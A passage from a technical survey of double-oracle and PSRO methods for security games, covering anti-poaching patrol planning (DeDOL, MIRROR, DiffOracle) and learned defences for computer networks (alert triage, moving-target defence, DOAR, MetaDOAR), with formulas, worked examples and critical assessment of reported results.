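Joint PSRO, which Marris and colleagues introduced in 2021, solves for these equilibria and, according to the survey, converges to one. Many distributions usually satisfy the constraints, so Joint PSRO picks the one with the highest Gini impurity, $1-\sum_s\mu(s)^2$, which spreads probability as evenly as the constraints allow. This makes the choice unique but not necessarily good for the players. For the patrol teams, the correlated equilibrium chosen this way sends both to the same site 41 per cent of the time and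 gives each an average payoff of only 0.88.

Correlated equilibria make sense for defenders who can share a signal, such as two patrol teams with a common dispatcher. An attacker and a defender normally have no mediator they would both consult, so in a general-sum game between them, the designer still has to choose among Nash equilibria or compute the best strategy for the defender to commit to.

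## Anti-poaching patrols: expert strategies in the pool and regret as the payoff

The choice of solver matters less when there is time for only a few rounds of training. In 2018, Wang and colleagues applied PSRO to their game of rangers, poachers and footprints, and on the larger maps three to five days of computing were enough for only four or five rounds. Their algorithm, DeDOL (a double oracle with deep Q-networks and "local modes"), is designed to get more out of each round, partly by starting from behaviour that people already consider sensible.

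### The footprint game

A ranger and a poacher move on a square grid. The ranger starts at a patrol post, and the poacher enters at a random entry point with a few snares. At each time step, both may move to a neighbouring cell or stay put, and the poacher may also set a snare. A snare in cell $(i,j)$ catches an animal with probability $P_{i,j}$ per time step and is removed from the game after a catch. The ranger gains utility by removing snares and catching the poacher, and loses utility whenever a snare catches an animal. The game is zero-sum and ends when the ranger has found the poacher and every snare, or when time runs out. Both players leave footprints, but each sees the other's only in its own current cell.

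The oracle is a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the total future reward of each action. The policy takes the action with the highest estimate. The ranger's network reads the map as a stack of 19 grids. Eight mark the poacher's footprints by direction, eight mark the ranger's own, and the other three give the ranger's position, the snares' success rates and the time. After action $a$ in state $s$ has led to reward $r$ and state $s'$, training reduces the squared error

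$$\Bigl(Q^{\theta}(s,a)-\bigl[r+\gamma\,Q^{\tilde\theta}\bigl(s',\arg\max_{a'}Q^{\theta}(s',a')\bigr)\bigr]\Bigr)^2,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the current weights and $\tilde\theta$ for an older copy that the program refreshes from time to time. Without the older copy, the target would shift with every update.

Against a poacher on a random walk, this learner did better than every hand-written patrol in the comparison. In one illustrated game, the ranger walked to a corner through cells with many animals, then followed the boundary until it found footprints, which led it to the poacher. It then went to the corner where the poacher must have entered and removed a snare there. A poacher trained against a ranger who patrols the boundary kept to the inner cells, and in one game it doubled back and left a misleading trail. An actor-critic learner did not converge. Wang and colleagues think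 it learned an average of all the patrol routes, which is a poor plan when the choice is between going left and going right.

### What DeDOL adds to PSRO

Plain PSRO started this game with randomly initialised networks. The best response to a nonsensical opponent may itself be easy to exploit, so the first few rounds achieve little. DeDOL puts a hand-written strategy in each pool instead. The poacher's is a random walk with preferences. Let $\bar P_k$ be the average success rate of snares in direction $k$, and let $I_k$ and $O_k$ be 1 if there are footprints entering or leaving on that side, and 0 otherwise. The poacher goes in direction $k$ with probability

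$$\frac{\exp(w_p\bar P_k+w_iI_k+w_oO_k)}{\sum_{m}\exp(w_p\bar P_m+w_iI_m+w_oO_m)}.$$

Wang and colleagues set the weights by showing experts how the poacher behaved under different settings and keeping the settings the experts found most reasonable. The ranger starts with "random sweeping", in which it heads for the edge of the park in a random direction, walks along the boundary until it finds footprints, and follows them. This simple rule is hard to beat because the poacher has to use its own footprints to mislead the ranger.

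Another problem is that a response may overfit to the restricted equilibrium. DeDOL therefore trains against the mixture

$$(1-\alpha)\,\sigma+\alpha\,u,$$

where $\sigma$ is the opponent's equilibrium mixture and $u$ gives every policy in the opponent's pool the same weight. Suppose the pool holds five policies and the equilibrium uses two of them equally. With $\alpha=0.15$, those two get 0.455 each, and the three that the equilibrium ignores get 0.03 each.

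A good response to this mixture may be a poor response to the equilibrium itself, so DeDOL tests each new policy before adding it. A policy enters the pool only if it does at least as well against the equilibrium as every policy already there. If both sides' new policies fail, the program discards them and trains another pair against the equilibrium alone. If those fail too, the loop ends. SNARES used a similar test for road checkpoints, but its final check was exact, whereas DeDOL's is another training run.

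Finally, a single network has trouble learning to deal with poachers from every entry point at once. DeDOL therefore first plays a separate game for each entry point, called a local mode, and runs these games in parallel. Training is faster in these games because the poacher always comes from the same place. DeDOL then merges the strategy pools and continues with random entry points. In this full game, the ranger doesn't know which of the specialized strategies it needs, and a mixture that is safe against poachers from one entry point may be easy to exploit from another.

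### Scores after a few rounds

On a 3×3 grid with four time steps and three snares, the game tree has about 45 million nodes, which is small enough to compute the poacher's exact best response. Wang and colleagues used this game to choose $\alpha$, testing maps with random animal densities and maps with the animals concentrated along two ridges. With $\alpha=0.15$ the ranger's expected utility was 0.73 on the random map and 0.64 on the ridge map, compared with 0.60 and 0.12 for $\alpha=0$. Utility did not rise steadily with $\alpha$, since $\alpha=0.1$ gave only 0.43 on the random map. The paper's main comparison reports 0.75 on the ridge map for what appears to be the same setting that gave 0.64 here. Differences of about 0.1 may therefore be noise, which makes the gain of 0.13 on the random map doubtful, though the gain of 0.52 on the ridge map is much larger.

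The next table shows the ranger's expected utility in the best round of each run. Higher is better.

| Map | Random sweeping, no training | Plain PSRO | DeDOL, random entry only | DeDOL, local modes then random entry | DeDOL, local modes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 random | −0.04 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| 3×3 ridges | −0.09 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| 5×5 random | −1.91 | −8.98 | −1.63 | −0.42 | −0.25 |
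| 5×5 ridges | −1.16 | −9.09 | −0.43 | 0.60 | −2.41 |
| 7×7 random | −4.06 | −10.65 | −2.00 | −0.54 | −1.72 |
| 7×7 ridges | −4.25 | −10.08 | −4.15 | −2.35 | −2.62 |

Counterfactual regret minimisation, which works directly on the game tree, did better than DeDOL on the small maps. With the same one-day running time, it reached 1.01 on the random map and 1.05 on the ridge map. However, it needs to store the whole tree, and the 5×5 game already has more than 10²⁰ distinct decision situations. DeDOL stores only its networks and a small payoff matrix.

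Nobody can compute the poacher's exact best response on the larger maps either. The scores there come from play against a separate poacher network, trained for longer than in an ordinary round, so a stronger poacher could lower any of them.

On the 7×7 random map, the best version of DeDOL scored 10.1 points more than plain PSRO. Random sweeping, a simple hand-written rule that involves no training, scored 6.6 points more than plain PSRO did after four rounds. On the small maps, where there was time for 16 rounds, plain PSRO did better than DeDOL with $\alpha=0$, slightly on one map (where it scored 0.65) and by a lot on the other (0.52). The hand-written strategies thus seem to have helped most when there was little time for training.

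Reporting only the best round also hides how unstable the runs were. With random entry throughout, the scores on the 7×7 random map were −4.06 for the starting pool and then −6.42, −2.00, −3.47 and −5.13. A user who took the latest solution would have done worse than with random sweeping. On the 3×3 random map, where the scores are exact, the ranger's utility also fell from 0.73 to 0.02 between the ninth and tenth rounds, so uneven training of the test poachers cannot explain all of the instability.

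The evidence for the local modes is similarly mixed. After merging the specialists, DeDOL had time for one round with random entry on each larger map. That round raised the score on the 7×7 random map from −2.05 to −0.54 but lowered it on the other three, including a drop from 0.60 to −0.98 on the 5×5 ridge map. On those three maps, mixing the specialists without further training gave the best results. Yet the version with local modes only, which trained its specialists for five rounds instead of four, scored −2.41 on the 5×5 ridge map. Single runs vary too much to rank the versions of DeDOL reliably, although all of them beat plain PSRO by a wide margin on the larger maps.

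### Elephants instead of random numbers

Wang and colleagues generated their animal densities artificially. *GUARD* (Krever, Černý and colleagues, 2025) instead builds patrol games from real data, including 3,183 recorded positions of six elephants in Lobéké National Park, Cameroon. It compares these games with versions that have randomly drawn payoffs.

The random zero-sum games were misleadingly complicated. Equilibria of the real games used only about 40 to 70 per cent as many strategies as those of the random games, and double oracle typically converged faster and more smoothly on the real games. In general-sum games where the defender commits first, the random versions were too simple. In the Lobéké game with patrols covering several targets, the best commitment mixed nine strategies, whereas the random versions needed two or fewer on average.

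Krever and colleagues also explain the second result mathematically. Suppose each side's payoffs are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and the defender has $n$ strategies. The attacker's best response to each strategy gives the defender a random payoff, and the defender can pick the strategy for which this payoff is highest. The defender's expected payoff is then $1-1/(n+1)$. With 99 strategies, the defender averages 0.99 without randomising, though real poachers' best responses are unlikely to leave the defender so well off.

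The GUARD games are simpler than DeDOL's in other ways. The ranger follows a fixed route, the poacher picks a target, and neither player uses footprints. The ready-made games last seven to nine time steps, compared with 75 in DeDOL's largest game, because the number of routes soon becomes too large for a payoff matrix.

Even with real animal positions, it is also uncertain how well patrols work. Krever and colleagues assumed that covering a target cuts the loss to a fifth, based on a reported apprehension rate of 80 per cent. But according to an estimate cited in the next study, rangers remove only about 10 per cent of snares and rarely catch poachers. A patrol that is optimal under one figure may be poor under the other.

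### Deterrence in Queen Elizabeth National Park

*Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security* (Xu, Perrault and colleagues, 2021) treats this kind of uncertainty as the opponent. If patrols catch few poachers and find few snares, they must work mainly by deterrence, so the researchers first checked whether deterrence occurs. They used seven years of records from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda, with 138,000 GPS points from patrols, to model the probability that rangers detect illegal activity in a one-kilometre square.

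More patrolling in a square was followed by less detected poaching there in the next period. The coefficient was negative for all five combinations of time periods, ranging from −0.31 to −0.04. More patrolling in neighbouring squares was associated with more poaching, which suggests that some poachers moved. Xu and colleagues regard this as the first clear evidence from real data that ranger patrols deter poachers. However, rangers also remove the snares they find, which could explain part of the later drop in detections.

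The simulated park uses the same pattern. In period $t$, the rangers divide a limited budget of effort among the squares, with $a_i^{(t)}$ between 0 and 1 going to square $i$. A poacher sets a snare there with probability

$$p_i^{(t)}=\operatorname{logistic}\Bigl(z_i+\beta\,a_i^{(t-1)}+\eta\sum_{j\text{ next to }i}a_j^{(t-1)}\Bigr),$$

where $\beta<0$ represents deterrence, $\eta>0$ represents displacement, and $z_i$ is the square's attractiveness to poachers. Snares reduce the wildlife in a square, current patrols limit the damage, and the remaining animals multiply. The rangers' score is the total wildlife at the end. Since today's patrols influence tomorrow's poaching, they need a policy for the whole period, not just a good allocation for one month.

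The rangers know only a range for each attractiveness value, and by default that range is 3 wide. If it runs from −1.5 to 1.5, the probability of a snare in an unpatrolled square with unpatrolled neighbours could be anything from 18 to 82 per cent.

### Why regret picks a different patrol

One way to deal with the uncertainty is to choose the policy with the best worst-case score. But some parks would lose most of their animals under any patrol, and preparing for those cases can mean giving up a lot everywhere else. Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2014) had therefore introduced a less conservative criterion, minimax regret, to security games in which the attacker's payoffs are uncertain. Xu and colleagues extended it to policies that act over many steps. If $r(\pi,z)$ is the expected score of policy $\pi$ when the unknown values are $z$, then

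$$\operatorname{regret}(\pi,z)=\max_{\pi'}r(\pi',z)-r(\pi,z),$$

and the rangers look for the policy whose largest regret over all possible $z$ is smallest.

This is the regret defined at the start, with a set of unknown values in place of the opponent's mixture. It is now the utility in the payoff matrix rather than a measure of a finished solution's quality. The rangers play a zero-sum game against "nature", a fictional opponent that picks $z$ and receives the rangers' regret as its payoff.

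Suppose there are only two policies and two possible environments.

| Policy | Score in environment 1 | Score in environment 2 | Regret in environment 1 | Regret in environment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

The worst-case score is 2 for A and 3 for B, so B is better by that criterion. But B scores only 1 point more than A in the bad environment and 4 points less in the good one. The worst-case regret is therefore 1 for A and 4 for B, so A is better under minimax regret. The rangers can lower the worst-case expected regret to 0.8 by choosing A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, which makes the expected regret equal in both environments. Mixing doesn't improve the worst-case score, so B alone remains the best choice by that criterion.

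The game over scores and the game over regret differ only in nature's incentives. In the game over scores, nature would always choose environment 2, where both policies do badly. In the game over regret, it looks for an environment in which the rangers could have done much better. The best possible score in each environment doesn't depend on the rangers' policy, so against a fixed mixture of environments, the policy with the highest expected score also has the lowest expected regret. The rangers' learner can therefore keep wildlife as its training reward even though the matrix contains regrets, and the stopping argument for double oracle still holds.

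### Estimating the best possible score

Xu and colleagues called their algorithm MIRROR. The rangers' oracle draws an environment from nature's mixed strategy and trains a policy with deep deterministic policy gradient, a reinforcement learning method for continuous actions such as amounts of patrol effort. The pool starts with several simple baseline policies, and rangers could add their own.

Nature's oracle has a harder task. To find an environment with high regret, it must know how well the best policy would do there, and that policy changes with the environment. The oracle therefore trains an alternative policy $\hat\pi$ together with the unknown values $z$. In each episode, it draws one of the rangers' policies $\pi$ from their current mixture and adjusts $\hat\pi$ and $z$ to increase

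$$r(\hat\pi,z)-r(\pi,z).$$

Retraining $\hat\pi$ from scratch after every small change in $z$ would take too long, so the program alternates between updating the policy, updating the environment and updating both.

The alternative policy may still fall short of the best one. Xu and colleagues noticed that a policy trained for one environment sometimes did worse there than a policy trained for a different one. MIRROR therefore makes several slight variants of nature's new environment, trains a policy for each, and adds these policies to the rangers' pool along with $\hat\pi$. It then estimates the best possible score in an environment as the highest score that any policy in the pool achieves there. Bad policies do no harm except to enlarge the matrix, and testing a policy takes much less computation than training one.

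As a result, a new policy can change old entries in the matrix. Suppose a new policy C scores 0 in environment 1 and 8 in environment 2. The best score in environment 2 rises from 3 to 8, so the regret there becomes 6 for A and 5 for B. The worst-case regrets are now 6 for A, 5 for B and 10 for C. If the rangers must settle on a single policy, they should switch from A to B, even though C has the highest worst-case regret. In ordinary double oracle, a new policy adds a row without changing the existing ones. MIRROR has to recalculate the regrets, but it can keep the scores and only needs to redo the subtraction.

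The estimated regrets therefore also tend to be too low. When the pool lacks the best policy for an environment, every policy looks better there than it is.

Xu and colleagues prove that MIRROR comes within any chosen tolerance of the minimax regret after finitely many rounds. The proof assumes that both oracles return true best responses. The experiments used neural networks as oracles and ran for at most ten rounds.

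The experiments compared MIRROR with four baselines in simulated parks with 25 to 100 squares. One baseline planned for the middle of each range and another acted at random. The other two used robust adversarial reinforcement learning, which trains the rangers alongside an adversary that changes the environment. In one version the adversary minimised the rangers' score, and in the other it maximised their regret. Averaged over 30 trials, MIRROR had the lowest maximum regret in every setting, and its lead grew with the length of the planning period. The regret-maximising version is the most informative comparison, because a method that aims for the best worst-case score is unlikely to have the lowest regret.

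The comparison was fair because all the methods faced the same environments and the same pool of rival policies, but every method's true regret could be higher. The default deterrence coefficient was −5, far stronger than the estimates from the Ugandan data, though part of that difference may come from how the two models scale patrol effort. MIRROR also performed best when the researchers varied the coefficient. Running times of 5 to 15 hours would be acceptable for rangers who plan once a month.

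### From ranges to distributions

MIRROR treats every value within a range as equally worth guarding against, even if the data make some much more plausible than others. *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) starts instead from a forecast. A diffusion model, the type of neural network behind many image generators, learns from past records and produces possible distributions of snares across the park. Nature may replace the forecast $p$ with any distribution $\tau$ that is close enough to it:

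$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\tau:\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau\,\|\,p)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi,\,s\sim\tau}\,[u(x,s)].$$

Here $x$ is a patrol plan, $s$ is a pattern of snares, and $u$ is the rangers' utility, which is again the payoff instead of regret. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another.

Standard double oracle cannot handle this limit on nature. It would build nature's mixture from a few individual snare patterns, and the divergence between such a mixture and a continuous forecast is not well defined. The algorithm, DiffOracle, solves this by treating each permitted distribution as a single strategy in nature's pool. Nature's best response to the rangers' mixture $\pi$ then has a simple form:

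$$\tau(s)\propto p(s)\,e^{-\lambda U(\pi,s)}.$$

Patterns that are bad for the rangers become more likely. If two patterns are equally likely in the forecast and give the rangers utilities of 6 and 10, then with $\lambda=0.5$ the pattern with utility 6 gets a probability of 0.88. Drawing samples from this reweighted distribution is hard, so DiffOracle uses a sequential sampling method.

The tests used artificial data and records from Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda, each with two patrol budgets. DiffOracle reduced average regret by 62 to 74 per cent and worst-case regret by 59 to 79 per cent compared with planning for the forecast alone. Both methods used the same diffusion model, so the improvement came from the planning. The model predicted poaching only about 4 per cent more accurately than linear regression. A simpler robust method without double oracle also did worse than DiffOracle.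 The experiments did not include MIRROR, so they don't show whether utility or regret is the better payoff. DiffOracle plans only one allocation of effort at a time, although the forecast depends on the previous month's patrols.

### Reducing the uncertainty

A better model of poachers would narrow the range of behaviour that nature can choose from. The main difficulty is that rangers record only what they find. If a square has a 50 per cent chance of containing snares, and a visit would detect them one time in ten, the chance is still 47 per cent after a visit that finds nothing. *Generative AI Against Poaching* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore models the presence of poaching and its detection separately. On a standard accuracy measure for rare events, where 1 is perfect, its average result for Murchison Falls was 0.411, compared with 0.384 for the best earlier type of model.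 For Queen Elizabeth National Park it was 0.205, compared with 0.186.

These gains are modest, and more data may not help much. Kong and colleagues train on at most three years of records, because staffing, prices and land use change too quickly for older records to be useful, and they find the parks too different to combine their data. Some of the uncertainty that MIRROR and DiffOracle guard against will therefore remain.

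Rangers can also learn from how poachers react to their patrols. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies this in a version of GUARD's Lobéké game with 23 patrol routes and 23 targets. The simulated poacher tends to choose the targets that are best against the current patrol mixture. The learner uses these choices to estimate what the poacher values, and it can adjust later patrols to learn more.

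Sometimes planners learn the true environment before the patrol begins, for example from a survey. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) covers this case, where planners can prepare only a few policies in advance and then choose among them. In the example with policies A and B, preparing both would reduce the worst-case regret from 1 to 0. In all of the paper's test problems, none of which concerned security, adding a second policy reduced regret more than adding any further policy, often to almost zero. The paper's algorithm finds exact solutions for a finite list of environments and deterministic, memoryless policies. Lutz and colleagues also prove that the problem is NP-hard even for a single policy, so approximations like MIRROR's are hard to avoid in large parks.

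### Patrols outside the simulator

DeDOL and MIRROR have been evaluated only in simulation, and DiffOracle only on artificial data and past records. Forecasting has come closer to practice. Kong and colleagues mention earlier models that were field-tested for one and five months, and they propose field pilots for their own.

Simpler games have advantages here too. *Improving Community-Participated Patrol for Anti-Poaching* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) models patrols by professional rangers and villagers in a tiger habitat in Northeast China. Each villager always patrols the same two-by-two-kilometre area, while the rangers can randomise. The poacher observes the strategy and attacks one target. An exact algorithm solves this game in time polynomial in the number of targets, so it needs no growing pool or learner. Wu and colleagues have presented the model to conservation agencies in 13 countries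 and plan to work with the local forest bureau on future patrols. However, the rangers in this simple model cannot react to anything they find on the way, such as a footprint.

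## Computer networks: learning responses when an action is a set of alerts or machines

DeDOL's ranger could only move to a neighbouring cell or stay put, so its deep Q-network had just a few values to estimate at each step. If the defender of a computer network can clean or disconnect any subset of $n$ machines, it has $2^n$ choices at each step, which is about a thousand for 10 machines and about $10^{30}$ for 100. Nobody can build a Q-network with $10^{30}$ outputs. The Q-network could easily take a subset as an input instead and estimate its value, but the defender would still have to search all the subsets for the one with the highest value.

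Two studies from 2019 avoided this search, one by describing the action with a few continuous numbers and the other by letting each player act on a single machine at a time. More recent work searches only part of the list, which scales to thousands of machines but may miss the most damaging attack.

### Which alerts to investigate

An intrusion detection system monitors network traffic and raises an alert when something matches a suspicious pattern. Most alerts are false alarms, and analysts have time to check only a few. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2019) models the choice of alerts as a zero-sum game. In each half-hour period, the defender sees how many alerts of each type are waiting, but not which attacks have taken place. The attacker sees the same counts and knows which alerts its own attacks caused. It also knows the defender's mixed strategy,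 though not which alerts the defender is about to check. Real attackers probably know less, which in a zero-sum game can only help the defender.

Both players have a budget. Checking an alert of type $t$ costs $C_t$, and the defender can spend at most $B$ per period. Attack $a$ costs $E_a$, and the attacker can spend at most $D$. The defender stops an attack by checking any one of the alerts it caused. If $N_t$ alerts of type $t$ are waiting, $S_{a,t}$ of them come from attack $a$, and the defender checks $x_t$ at random, the attack escapes with probability

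$$\prod_t \binom{N_t-S_{a,t}}{x_t}\Big/\binom{N_t}{x_t}.$$

The defender loses $L_a$ for each attack that escapes.

Attacks that raise few alerts are therefore much harder to catch. In the main experiment, a brute-force attack on passwords raised 1,230 alerts of a type that had about 7,200 false alarms per period. A defender who checked 20 alerts of that type would catch the attack 96 per cent of the time. A web attack raised six alerts among about 1,600 false ones, and would escape 18 per cent of the time even if the defender checked 400.

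Alerts of the same type are interchangeable, so the defender only has to divide its budget among the types. In this experiment, its neural network outputs seven fractions, one for each type. The attacker's network outputs a probability for each attack, and the program scales these so that the expected cost fits the attacker's budget. A sampled set of attacks may still exceed the budget, but this only makes the simulated attacker stronger.

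Continuous outputs make it possible to use an actor–critic method, in which one network, the actor, selects an action and another, the critic, estimates the total future reward after that action. The program calculates how the critic's estimate would change if each number in the action rose slightly, then adjusts the actor to raise the estimate. The oracle, DDPG-MIX, adapts the deep deterministic policy gradient method (DDPG), which MIRROR used for patrols, to a mixture of opponents.

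The pools start with policies that spread each budget evenly. In every round, a linear program like the one for the hidden sensors finds the equilibrium mixtures over the pools. The loop converged in fewer than 15 rounds. Tong and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in the conference version that continuous outputs allow infinitely many policies, so double oracle's guarantee of finite convergence no longer applies.

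The researchers ran Suricata, an open-source intrusion detection system, on recorded traffic from ten ordinary desktops and five attacking laptops. To imitate a larger network, they multiplied the average number of false alerts by 100, to about 92,000 per half hour. With a defence budget of 1,000 checks, the learned policy did about 50 per cent better than dividing the budget evenly among the alert types.

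Following Suricata's priority levels was worse than dividing the budget evenly. About 48,000 false alerts per period had top priority, so a defender with 1,000 checks never reached the lower levels. Four of the seven attacks raised alerts only at those lower levels, so an attacker could use these four without risk.

The learned policy did only about 5 per cent worse when the defender misjudged the attacker's budget. In a smaller test on credit card fraud, it typically did at least 25 per cent better than an even split and two earlier game-theoretic methods, GAIN and RIO. RIO did up to 13 per cent better than the learned policy against a simple greedy attacker, but RIO's losses rose by nearly 18 per cent when the attacker planned more carefully.

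The attackers in these tests were also trained by DDPG-MIX and may have fallen short of the best possible attack, so the true losses could be higher. The learned defence is a mixture that reacts to the alert counts, which makes it harder to exploit than fixed priorities. The trained attackers may therefore have fallen further short against it, which would exaggerate its lead. The tests also left out one of the eight classes of attack because it raised no alerts. A real attacker would have every reason to use that class, since no choice of alerts could catch it.

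### One server at a time

A moving-target defence keeps changing a system's configuration so that what an attacker has learned about it goes out of date. *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense* (Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka, 2019) studies a game with ten servers. At each step, the attacker may probe one server and the defender may reimage one, which means reinstalling it from a clean copy. Counting the option of doing nothing, each player has 11 actions, which is few enough for a deep Q-network. If players could choose any subset of the servers, each would have 1,024.

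If the attacker has probed a server $\rho$ times, the next probe takes control of it with probability $1-e^{-0.05(\rho+1)}$, which is 5 per cent for the first probe and 39 per cent for the tenth. Reimaging the server erases the attacker's progress and control, but takes the server offline for seven steps.

Let $n_c$ be the number of servers that are online and under a player's control, $n_d$ the number offline, and $M$ the total. The player's utility at each step is

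$$w\,f\!\left(\frac{n_c}{M}\right)+(1-w)\,f\!\left(\frac{n_c+n_d}{M}\right),\qquad f(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-5(x-0.2)}}.$$

A player with $w=1$ values only the servers it controls, while a player with $w=0$ values offline servers as much as those it controls. Each probe also subtracts 0.2 from the attacker's payoff. In the main setting, the defender has $w=1$ and the attacker has $w=0$, so the attacker also gains from disrupting the service. If the defender controls all ten servers and takes one offline, its utility falls by only 0.01 per step, but the attacker's rises by 0.11. The game is therefore general-sum, and its solver searches for an approximate Nash equilibrium of a matrix with two payoffs in each cell.

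The defender sees the probes but doesn't know whether they succeeded. If nobody has probed a server recently, it may be safe, or the attacker may already control it. The defender's neural network therefore also receives how long ago each server was last probed and last reimaged. These times are much more compact than the full history.

The pools started with hand-written strategies, and payoffs settled after about four training runs per player, each taking an hour and a half. The learned defence was good but hardly better than the best hand-written rules. Against three active hand-written attackers it scored about 88, while one of the hand-written defences scored between 89 and 93. Against the learned attacker, the learned defence scored 92.4 and the hand-written one 91.3. That gap is smaller than the variation between repeated runs, where the defender's equilibrium payoff ranged from 87.3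 to 88.7.

The starting pool made little difference. When both pools contained only a policy of doing nothing, the defender's equilibrium payoffs were between 88.9 and 90.2. The utility function mattered much more. When the defender had no penalty for offline servers and the attacker valued only control, the equilibrium payoffs were exactly the same as if nobody attacked. Reimaging then does not lower the defender's payoff, so an attacker is unlikely to gain enough to offset the penalty for its probes.

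### DOAR: scoring one machine at a time

*CyGym* allows actions on any subset of machines. Its test case is based on Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored campaign that has compromised critical infrastructure in the United States since at least mid-2021. The simulated network starts with ten devices, mostly Windows servers, and devices join or leave during a 30-step episode. The attacker permanently owns five of the devices and has compromised 40 per cent of the others at the start.

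Neither player sees the whole state. The defender knows how its machines are configured and receives anomaly scores, but can't see which machines the attacker has compromised. The attacker knows which machines it has compromised, but has to probe the network to discover the rest. It may also have a zero-day, an exploit that the defender doesn't know about. Both players know the probability distribution the zero-day is drawn from, but only the attacker knows which one it has.

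The attacker earns 1 for each machine it compromises, or 10 if it attacks through a domain controller, a server that manages access for the whole network. The defender earns 1 for each unit of ordinary work that its machines complete. Scans, upgrades and network restorations from a backup directly reduce its payoff and also interrupt this work. The game is therefore general-sum. Later work used the same simulator to test methods that fill the payoff matrix with fewer simulations.

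The solution method, DOAR, is a PSRO loop with an actor–critic learner that uses the critic to search for an action. An ordinary actor would output a long vector, and a program would turn it into an action by taking the largest number in each block. This rarely produces a good combination because the program chooses each part of the action separately.

Suppose there are four machines, which the defender can clean or upgrade. The critic estimates the total future reward if the defender does one thing to one machine and leaves the others alone:

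| Machine | Do nothing | Clean | Upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.1 |

1. For each machine, keep the $K$ options with the highest estimates. With $K=2$, "do nothing" and "clean" remain for all four. (The experiments used $K=5$.)
2. For each machine, draw one of the remaining options with probability proportional to $e^{Q/\tau}$, where $Q$ is the estimate and $\tau$ controls the amount of randomness. With $\tau=0.5$, as in the experiments, the probabilities of "clean" are 0.88, 0.45, 0.77 and 0.40.
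3. Merge the draws into one action. The most likely result is to clean machines 1 and 3, with a probability of 22 per cent.

This takes 12 estimates, compared with 31 possible joint actions of a single type. With 20 machines, it would take 60 estimates, compared with more than two million joint actions.

The paper calls this a critic-guided coordinate-ascent beam search. Coordinate ascent usually improves one part of a solution while keeping the current choices for the others. Here, the critic scores each machine as if the defender took no action on the others, and it never scores the merged action. The merged action can have only one type, so if one machine gets "clean" and another gets "upgrade", the published rule applies the type with the higher number to both.

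The next table shows the results against the learned attacker. The preset defence scans every seven days and resets the network every thirty. The two players' payoffs are on different scales.

| Defence | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff with a zero-day | Defender's payoff with a zero-day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOAR | 1,328 | −14.7 | 612 | −32.4 |
| None | 1,274 | −38.4 | 954 | −108.4 |
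| Preset | 840 | −442.2 | 780 | −1,500.1 |

DOAR clearly gives the defender the highest utility of these. But without a zero-day, the attacker earned slightly more against DOAR than against no defence, and much more than against the preset routine. The preset routine protected the machines, but its lost work and defence costs were high. In the zero-day experiments, work had only a hundredth of the weight, and DOAR reduced the attacker's payoff by more than a third. The change in weight may explain much of this difference, though the exploits changed too.

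Most of the attacker's payoff came from machines it held from the start. Without attacking, it would still have earned 971 of its 1,328 points against DOAR.

Varying one setting at a time gave similar results. The defender scanned less when work became more valuable or defence carried a larger penalty. It also scanned less on larger networks, where a scan covers a smaller share of the machines. The attacker compromised more of the defender's machines on these networks. Knowing the attacker's zero-day helped the defender most when there were few possible zero-days.

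These experiments show how the solution depends on the game's settings, but they don't isolate the effect of the search. The only comparison between the search and an ordinary actor is an illustration on an artificial two-dimensional surface, where the ordinary actor got stuck in a poor region.

### MetaDOAR: choosing the machines first

DOAR still scores options for every machine, which becomes slow on large networks. Lanier and Vorobeychik therefore added a filter that first picks a few promising machines. DOAR then runs its search on those alone. In the experiments, the number of machines that pass the filter is

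$$k=\lceil \log_{10}(\max(10,M))\rceil,$$

where $M$ is the size of the network. Each player can thus act on only one machine per step in a network of 10, three in a network of 1,000 and four in a network of 10,000. An episode has 100 steps, so on the largest of these networks a defender could clean at most 400 machines, although about 4,000 are compromised at the start.

To choose the machines, one small neural network turns the player's observation into a list of numbers $h$, and another turns the features of machine $i$ into a list $z_i$. The machine's score is $z_i\cdot h+b$, where $b$ is a learned constant. The features are a random identifier, the number of connections, and flags for whether the machine is visible and whether the attacker owns it. The simulator supplies the ownership flag, so if the defender's filter uses it, the defender has information that the original game hides.

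Training adjusts the scores so that the average score of the selected machines predicts the reward at that step. Suppose two selected machines have scores of 0.2 and 0.6, and the reward is 1. The prediction was 0.4, so both scores rise, even if only one of the machines contributed. The filter also uses only the immediate reward, so it may undervalue a machine whose cleaning pays off later. Lanier and Vorobeychik describe this rule as a heuristic and don't claim that it converges.

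MetaDOAR also saves the critic's estimates and reuses them when a similar state comes up again. Two states count as similar if their summaries match to three decimal places. It deletes an estimate when the machine or one of its direct neighbours changes, or after 50 steps. It also recalculates a random 1 per cent of the estimates it would otherwise reuse, and deletes all saved estimates every 200 steps.

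The table shows average utility per machine in equilibrium over two random seeds. The fourth column gives the best result among five other learning methods, including ordinary and hierarchical multi-agent learners.

| Machines | Machines selected per step | DOAR | Best other method | MetaDOAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 24.88 | 50.01 | 51.52 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.008 | 2.27 | 2.97 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.996 | 0.96 | 1.50 |
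| 1,000 | 3 | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.140 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.010 |

MetaDOAR scored highest at every network size. On 10 machines, its lead over the next best method was far smaller than the reported error of about 23, but on 1,000 machines it scored twice as high as the next best, with small errors.

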